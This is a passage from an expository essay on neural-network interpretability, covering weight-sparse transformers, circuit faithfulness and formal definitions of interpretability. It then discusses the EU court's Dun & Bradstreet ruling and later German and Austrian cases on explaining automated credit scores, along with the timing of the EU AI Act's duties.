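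Fewer explanations qualify if they must predict the activations. In the small network, only the formulas for u and v predict every internal value, and the readings with "or" and "and" summarize them. But those formulas are just the network's own calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that every network has a complete explanation of this kind, but consider it too long and unilluminating to be a good one. There is only one record of what a network computed on a given input, but for a large model nobody can understand that record without simplifying it, and different simplifications can be equally accurate. The argument therefore supports the claim that explanations of a network can be right or wrong, but not that only one can be right.

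### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation, without trying to identify that interpretation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one model's internal values into another's. If two models work the same way, a variant of one should be about as close to the other model as to its own original. The score is near 1 when the models are indistinguishable by this measure and near 0 when they are distinguishable.

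Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers they had built to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers used four procedures based on sorting and two based on counting, with 100 variants of each. Models that used the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with the two names, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, so researchers could study the smaller model and apply what they learn to the larger one.

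This method preserves the idea that models can share a mechanism even if people can describe it in several ways. A company could use it to check whether a retrained model works the same way as the old one. But knowing that two models work alike does not explain how either works, so it does not make them transparent under the mechanistic definition. Users of the method must also decide which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, which is harder if the task has several circuits. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail.

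### Several accounts for different purposes

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could settle which explanation to choose, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit.

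The two circuits in GPT-2 illustrate this reply. An engineer can keep either circuit and delete the rest to get a smaller model for choosing names, or remove either to stop the model from doing the task. Both accounts are true and useful as long as they claim only that a circuit is sufficient, or that the model fails without it. It would be wrong to infer from either account that the other circuit plays no part.

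Differences in purpose don't explain every conflict between explanations, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. If one explanation locates "and" in u and another locates it in v, they predict different results for some swaps, and an engineer who plans to change u needs to know which is right. If no available test can distinguish the two explanations, she can rely only on the predictions they share.

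The pragmatic reply therefore preserves most of the practical value of mechanistic knowledge, but it changes the definition of transparency. Knowing a model's mechanism is no longer enough, because people must also say what their account is for, how detailed it is and which intervention tests it has passed. The structural definition avoids this difficulty for input-output constraints. For example, whether more debt can ever raise a credit score doesn't depend on which circuit a researcher finds.

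## Transformers trained to keep few connections

A lender can rely on a credit score constrained to be monotonic without knowing how the network computes it. Builders can also constrain a network to make its mechanism easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by training language models in which almost every weight is zero.

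A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Neurons combine the channels of a single token, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After many layers, the model predicts the next token from the last token's channels.

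In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel. With 2,000 channels, each neuron has about 4,000 connections. Neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron does.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that rate, a neuron with 4,000 possible connections has about four. This favors giving each concept its own neuron or channel, because a neuron with four connections can't detect a concept spread over hundreds of channels.

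To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple coding tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86% on each task. Their pruning method learns which nodes (neurons and channels) to keep and freezes the others at their average values. By this measure, a model is more interpretable if its circuits have fewer connections on average.

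The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task. Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. The researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

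### Closing strings and counting brackets

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to quotation marks. One is positive for both kinds. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
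2. Where the string should end, an attention head in a later layer gives most weight to the token that activated the first neuron, and copies the second neuron's value from it.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets after ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. A list with one open bracket after ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes one.

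Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that long lists would cause errors. In the example, two open brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Tests on short lists without such comments would have given no reason to expect either failure.

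The researchers interpreted only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. None of the three was isolated from the rest of the network, and the components involved in counting brackets had 1,500 connections to it. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

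A small circuit can give the right answers and still work differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar two-layer models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which "when" had to follow "when rita went to the woods" and "is" had to follow the same phrase about Leo. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "she" and "he".

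Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can choose the last word by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Both rules work when the two names differ in gender, and Drori used only such sentences for pruning. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that met the accuracy target were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, so they were behaviourally faithful to the model only on the kind of sentence used to find them.

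Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary restores whichever deleted nodes would do the most damage. A circuit that works only because the deleted nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test.

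Comparisons between circuits can mislead too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. A dense model and a sparse one appeared to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. The overlap between the circuits' connections was low and sometimes close to chance.

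### Explaining one weight at a time

All these circuits depend on someone first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand single weights without choosing a task.

They set one weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short programs, each of which tried to describe those places. To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and calculated how much of the damage this avoided:

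recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

They then restored the weight only where the description did *not* apply, used the same formula, and called the result the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.341, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.349, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, so the description passes. This description fit one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model almost perfectly.

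Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested that model, two models that Drori had trained (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The last column of the table counts only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
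| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models had a clear advantage, which remained when other language models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages then changed by up to about 30 points. Weights with large effects were also easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed reliably.

Still, 85% of the non-zero weights tested in the best model did not pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation is true only because they count the zeros, which need none. Some weights may have failed because the descriptions covered only a few neighbouring tokens and could not easily express a condition such as being inside an open string. Even a successful description identifies only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

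### Cheaper ways to get few connections

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect anyone to build leading models this way, but they hope to study sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the patterns they find in dense models too.

To connect the two kinds of model, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translated activations between the two. In the sparse model, they found the channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change, meant to make the dense model end a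 line with a colon, worked less well. These results suggest that the dense model contains related information, but don't show that it uses the same circuit.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model and replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

The method inserts intermediate units, each with only a few connections, between a matrix's inputs and outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and adjusting the non-zero values gave a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The replacement needed 20.6 million tokens of text and the sparse model 2.88 billion, though the replacement also benefited from GPT-2's original training.

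The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, but only one of its matrices was replaced. The replacement for GPT-2 is only an approximation, and the final adjustment trained it to predict text, not to imitate GPT-2. A circuit in the replacement might therefore differ from the one in GPT-2.

A different constraint limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then predicted from the description when that neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model's neuron layers were eight times as wide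 as the dense model's, a much smaller penalty than a factor of 100, but nobody has shown that this would hold for large models.

### Sparse wiring compared with monotonicity

In a transformer trained to keep few connections, a channel can't directly affect a neuron it isn't connected to, whatever the input. Anyone with the weights can check which connections are missing, just as an auditor can check Equifax's network for negative paths. But information from the channel can still reach the neuron through other neurons, so this guarantee reveals little about how the output depends on the input.

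It reveals nothing about the direction of an input's effect. For example, the network

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

has two hidden units and only four non-zero weights, yet its output falls until x reaches 0 and then rises. For text, the question of direction hardly makes sense, because a quotation mark is not more or less than a bracket.

A lender can use monotonicity to produce reason codes as soon as a model is trained, but researchers with a sparse transformer still have to find the circuit, work out what its parts do and test whether the full model uses it. The tests on pronouns show that they can get this wrong even when the circuit is small and easy to read. Sparsity is therefore a structural constraint that is useful mainly because it helps people find the mechanism, and its success depends on how much of the mechanism they find.

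### Agreement between a model and its user

Two recent proposals try to state, in one condition, what all interpretable models have in common. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as *inference equivariance*: a model is interpretable to a user if both reach the same conclusions from the same inputs. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning and τ a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The condition is

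τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Running the model and then translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer.

Suppose a model classifies pictures of zeros and ones. Its first input is 1 if the digit is a one, its second is 1 if the digit is red, and its output is 1 for even numbers. For a picture with the inputs (0, 0), the model returns 1, which translates as "even". The user translates the inputs as "not a one, not red", infers that the digit is zero, and also concludes "even". The model is fully interpretable to this user if the two agree on all the pictures, and partly interpretable if they agree on only some.

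The condition resembles the causal abstraction test from the previous section, but it involves no changes inside the network. Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle under this condition, because a suitable h always exists. Even a copy of the model would qualify, so the definition excludes little until someone specifies what a particular person can infer. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) therefore includes bounded reasoning among its premises.

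Checking the condition directly is rarely possible, because even a picture with 100 black-or-white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend models that first reduce the input to a few concepts. With five yes-or-no concepts, a user has only 32 combinations to check. This works only if the concepts keep all the relevant information and the user understands them correctly. MonoNet had the same difficulty with its hidden features.

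Suppose all a borrower knows about the model is that more debt never raises her score. She can't predict her score, so the model is not interpretable to her if its output is the score. But if the question is which of two applicants, identical except for their debts, scores at least as high, she can always answer correctly. Under inference equivariance, a monotonic model therefore counts as interpretable to her only for the comparisons that monotonicity settles. A formula that reproduced every score would make the model fully interpretable to her, even if she knew nothing about its hidden units. In this respect, the definition is close to Räz's idea of understanding a function.

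In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero and colleagues added three conditions, including one on the model's structure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers who look only for structure that suits human concepts may miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

### Explanations of parts that add up

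Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require an explanation to fit a model's parts as well as its behaviour. They separate the model's diagram, which shows its parts and how they connect, from what each part computes. Write ⟦f⟧ for the calculation that part f performs. One mapping, I_S, assigns an explanation to each part according to its place in the diagram. Another, I_C, assigns an explanation to a calculation according to how it behaves. The two must agree:

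I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧) for every part f.

The explanations of the parts must also combine, along the connections in the diagram, into an explanation of the whole model.

Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies an animal and its colour. Suppose a researcher labels one part of the model "colour". Its behaviour supports the label if it gives the same result for a black cat and a black dog, but a different result for a white cat. If its result depends on the animal instead, the label is wrong, even if it looks sensible in the diagram. When the original parts mix the two jobs, Gauderis and colleagues allow the researcher to redraw the model with one part for each, provided that the model's outputs stay the same.

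Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" is a true label for every part. They therefore also require that someone be able to reconstruct each part's calculation from its explanation, to within a chosen error. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. This would explain why sparse models are often easier to understand, but it assumes that short descriptions are also understandable, which they treat as a conjecture.

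Under this proposal, the proof that a network with positive weights is monotonic is a kind of compositional interpretation. Every part can have the label "never falls when its inputs rise", each label is true of the part's calculation, and together the labels imply that the whole network is monotonic. But the explanation is not faithful enough, because nobody could reconstruct a unit's calculation from that label.

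If the internals are unknown, the diagram has only one part, the model itself. The model can still be correctly labeled "monotonic", but nobody could reconstruct the function from that label. A complete formula for the scores would be an acceptable explanation under that one-part diagram, even if the network computed them by different steps. An explanation of the mechanism therefore needs a diagram that divides the model into the parts it actually uses to compute the scores, and researchers have to establish that division by experiment.

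## The EU court's ruling on explaining a credit score

A person turned down by a model needs an explanation she can use now, but researchers may need months to work out how a network computes its outputs. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define this phrase. The EU's highest court interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), Case C-203/22. The judges described the right in terms of a mechanism, but added that facts about inputs and outputs might be enough.

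### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that its method was a protected trade secret, but in 2019 a federal court found that the company had infringed the GDPR.

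Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It had also reported a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

Knowing that the factors in a score are weighted equally explains almost nothing about the score. If a score is the average of three factors, someone with values of 90, 80 and 85 scores 85, while someone with 10, 20 and 15 scores 15, and the weights are equal in both cases. CK would also have needed to know how the company turned facts such as her address into numbers.

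The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, refused to act because it thought the company had already said enough. CK challenged this refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which then had to specify exactly what the company owed her. As Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) explains in its referral to the Court of Justice, it appointed a university professor to advise it. The expert concluded that CK needed at least:

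- the personal data that the company had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced her score;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The formula had to be simple and give CK's actual score when someone entered her data. For each factor, the company also had to state where the points would next rise or fall. For example, if it gave 10 points for ages 25 to 34 and 14 points for ages 35 to 44, a 33-year-old would learn that turning 35 would add 4 points.

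The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer. The company would have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, covering at least 100 people. It would then have to document all of them in the same way, or at least 25 that the court chose. If the results cast doubt on the formula, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

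Comparing the formula with other people's scores tests its behavioural faithfulness, but a formula that reached the right scores without following the same steps as the company's software would still pass. Only the inspection of the systems would test explanatory faithfulness.

### The court's reasoning

The Verwaltungsgericht asked whether the GDPR required this much detail. The Court of Justice began with the wording, which varies between languages. In some versions the information must be useful or relevant, while the English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles" in place of "logic".

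The judges then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for those decisions. The judges therefore held in paragraph 57 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" and of its result. In paragraph 58, they described this as an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

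So far, this resembles the mechanistic definition. The words "actually applied" also seem to require an explanation that is faithful to how the score was produced, not just a formula that gives the right score.

But in paragraph 59 the judges held that even the most complete mechanistic accounts, such as a complex formula on its own or a detailed description of every step, are not enough because they are not concise and intelligible. Even when the process is complex, paragraph 61 requires the company to describe the procedure and principles so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used that data.

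In paragraph 62, the judges wrote that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent if it told CK how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company could work this out by changing an input and running the model again, even if no one knows how the model works internally.

One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to treat a correct statement of how different inputs would change the result as information about the procedure actually applied. But paragraph 62 is only a suggestion to the Vienna court, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment repeats the requirement to explain the procedure and principles and does not mention changed inputs. A cautious company would therefore explain the procedure and principles and also state how different inputs would change the result.

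The phrase "procedure and principles" might cover both definitions of transparency. A procedure is a mechanism, and a structural constraint, such as a rule that more debt never raises a score, could reasonably count as a principle. The judges did not discuss such constraints, so this reading is untested.

### Checking the explanation

The judges took the word "mechanism" from their Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules. In that opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) said, as the court later ruled, that companies need not disclose their algorithms. But he wanted them to describe their criteria and the weight of each. He also argued that a person must be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

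The Court of Justice did not adopt this test. It treated the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the good result it had reported to CK and the profile behind the refusal. This requirement would expose an inconsistency as obvious as the one in her case, but someone given a plausible, false explanation might have no way to tell that it was false.

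A court or regulator is better placed to check, since a formula too complex to help CK may still help an expert advising a judge. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled that Austria could not apply a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

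### Three models and one refusal

To see what the ruling would require in practice, consider an applicant with debts of €10,000 and one missed payment whom a company refuses.

Suppose first that the company uses a short rule list. It refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, refuses anyone with debts above €8,000, and accepts everyone else. The company can send her the whole list, and she can see that the second rule caused the refusal and that it would have accepted her with debts of €8,000 or less. This satisfies every paragraph of the judgment and both definitions of transparency.

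But the rules must be the ones the company used to decide. If a lender sent out a simplified list of rules, it might agree with the lender's model in only 90% of cases, like the explanations in Rawshan and colleagues' study. The list would then imply a different decision from the model's for one applicant in ten, and it might misdescribe the procedure for all of them.

Now suppose the company uses a network that is monotonic in every input. Nobody can state its procedure in a few lines, but the company can find the highest debt at which it would have accepted her. It tries the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. With amounts in whole euros, this takes at most 14 runs. It can then tell her, for example, that it would have accepted her with debts of €6,200 or less. It can say "or less" only because the network is monotonic, since it has tested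 only a few of the lower amounts.

Suppose instead that the network has no such constraint but researchers have documented it completely. Sending the applicant every weight and calculation would not be enough under paragraph 59. The company would have to condense the documentation into an explanation she could follow, which might be as hard as it is for the language models whose circuits researchers have studied. But it could use the documentation to check that its explanation was true, which the owner of a monotonic network might be unable to do.

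The company could also calculate the effect of changing her data, as it could for any model it can run. Without monotonicity, the answer might be misleading. The network might accept debts between €3,000 and €4,000 and refuse everything above and below. The company could then truthfully tell her that she would have passed with debts of €3,500, but she would fail again if she paid off all her debts. To rule this out, the company might have to try every lower amount, and every combination of values if she might change several inputs.

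Paragraph 62 doesn't require the changes to make sense, either. With a model like the unconstrained network in Equifax's comparison, a company could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had owed more.

### Leaving out one entry at a time

Two months after the ruling, a German court based an order on paragraph 62. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a woman sued the credit agency SCHUFA after several banks had refused her loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score and state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. It also awarded her €3,000, citing the powerlessness of someone who can't tell which of her data count against her.

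LG Bayreuth considered this information more useful than the algorithm, which it thought an applicant could do nothing with. It expected the figures to help people avoid behaviour that lowers their scores. SCHUFA had said it intended to give similar information in future cases.

The method can miss the reason for a low score. Suppose a model subtracts 30 points from anyone who has an unpaid bill, a recent change of address, or both. If an applicant has both, leaving out either one doesn't change her score, because the other still triggers the deduction. Her notice would show no effect for either item, even though together they lowered her score by 30 points.

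The court anticipated part of this problem by requiring SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and report their joint effect. That would work for two unpaid bills, but an unpaid bill and a change of address are not obviously similar. Requiring the model to be additive would help, because each item would then contribute the same number of points whatever else is in the file. This model is already monotonic in both items, so requiring monotonicity would not help.

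Leaving out an item also differs from changing it. An agency can easily recalculate a score without one unpaid bill, but if the model needs an age, the agency would have to substitute a different one, and the result would depend on its choice, much as reason codes depend on the baseline. And an applicant can't delete a true record of an unpaid bill, so knowing how much it lowered her score may not tell her what to do next.

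### Who gets an explanation

Regulators and courts have since expected explanations to concern the individual. In a circular, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority told credit agencies that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough. It said they could, for example, report the effect of different data, and warned that violations could lead to fines.

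In late 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against SCHUFA in the case of a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weighting behind the score. A summary from the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the court required SCHUFA to give an individual account of the procedures and principles it actually applied. This requirement is closer to paragraph 58 than to the Bayreuth court's list of alternative scores.

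Other courts have stressed the limits of the right. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (OLG Bamberg, 2026), a German appeal court gave its preliminary view that Article 15(1)(h) does not cover every processing step or the underlying algorithms. It also saw no evidence that a score had decided whether the claimant got a flat, since a landlord might have had many other reasons for the decision.

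Austria's highest administrative court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had relied on the possibility that the score influenced a decision about him. The higher court held that the right to an explanation applies only if an automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect was actually made. A person who merely wants to know how an agency scores her may therefore have no such right, however opaque the model is.

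The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute, so CK's case returned to the Verwaltungsgericht in Vienna. That court still had to decide which of the expert's items the company must provide, and it appears not to have published a decision since the ruling.

### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used to assess people's credit. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make a system's operation transparent enough for the organisations that use it, rather than the people it affects, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article does not require monotonicity or any other constraint, or require anyone to know the full mechanism, though either might help a bank interpret a score.

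Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on a high-risk system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This wording refers less to the inside of the model than the Court of Justice's term "mechanism" does. But the right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose score a bank employee considered alongside other evidence. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so cases like CK's remain under the GDPR.

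National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The delay also applies to Article 13, which is one of these obligations.

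Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13. ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 did not move. If Article 86 follows that date, the right to an explanation already exists, but until December 2027 a bank may have to explain decisions it made using a system whose developer is not yet required by Article 13 to make it interpretable.
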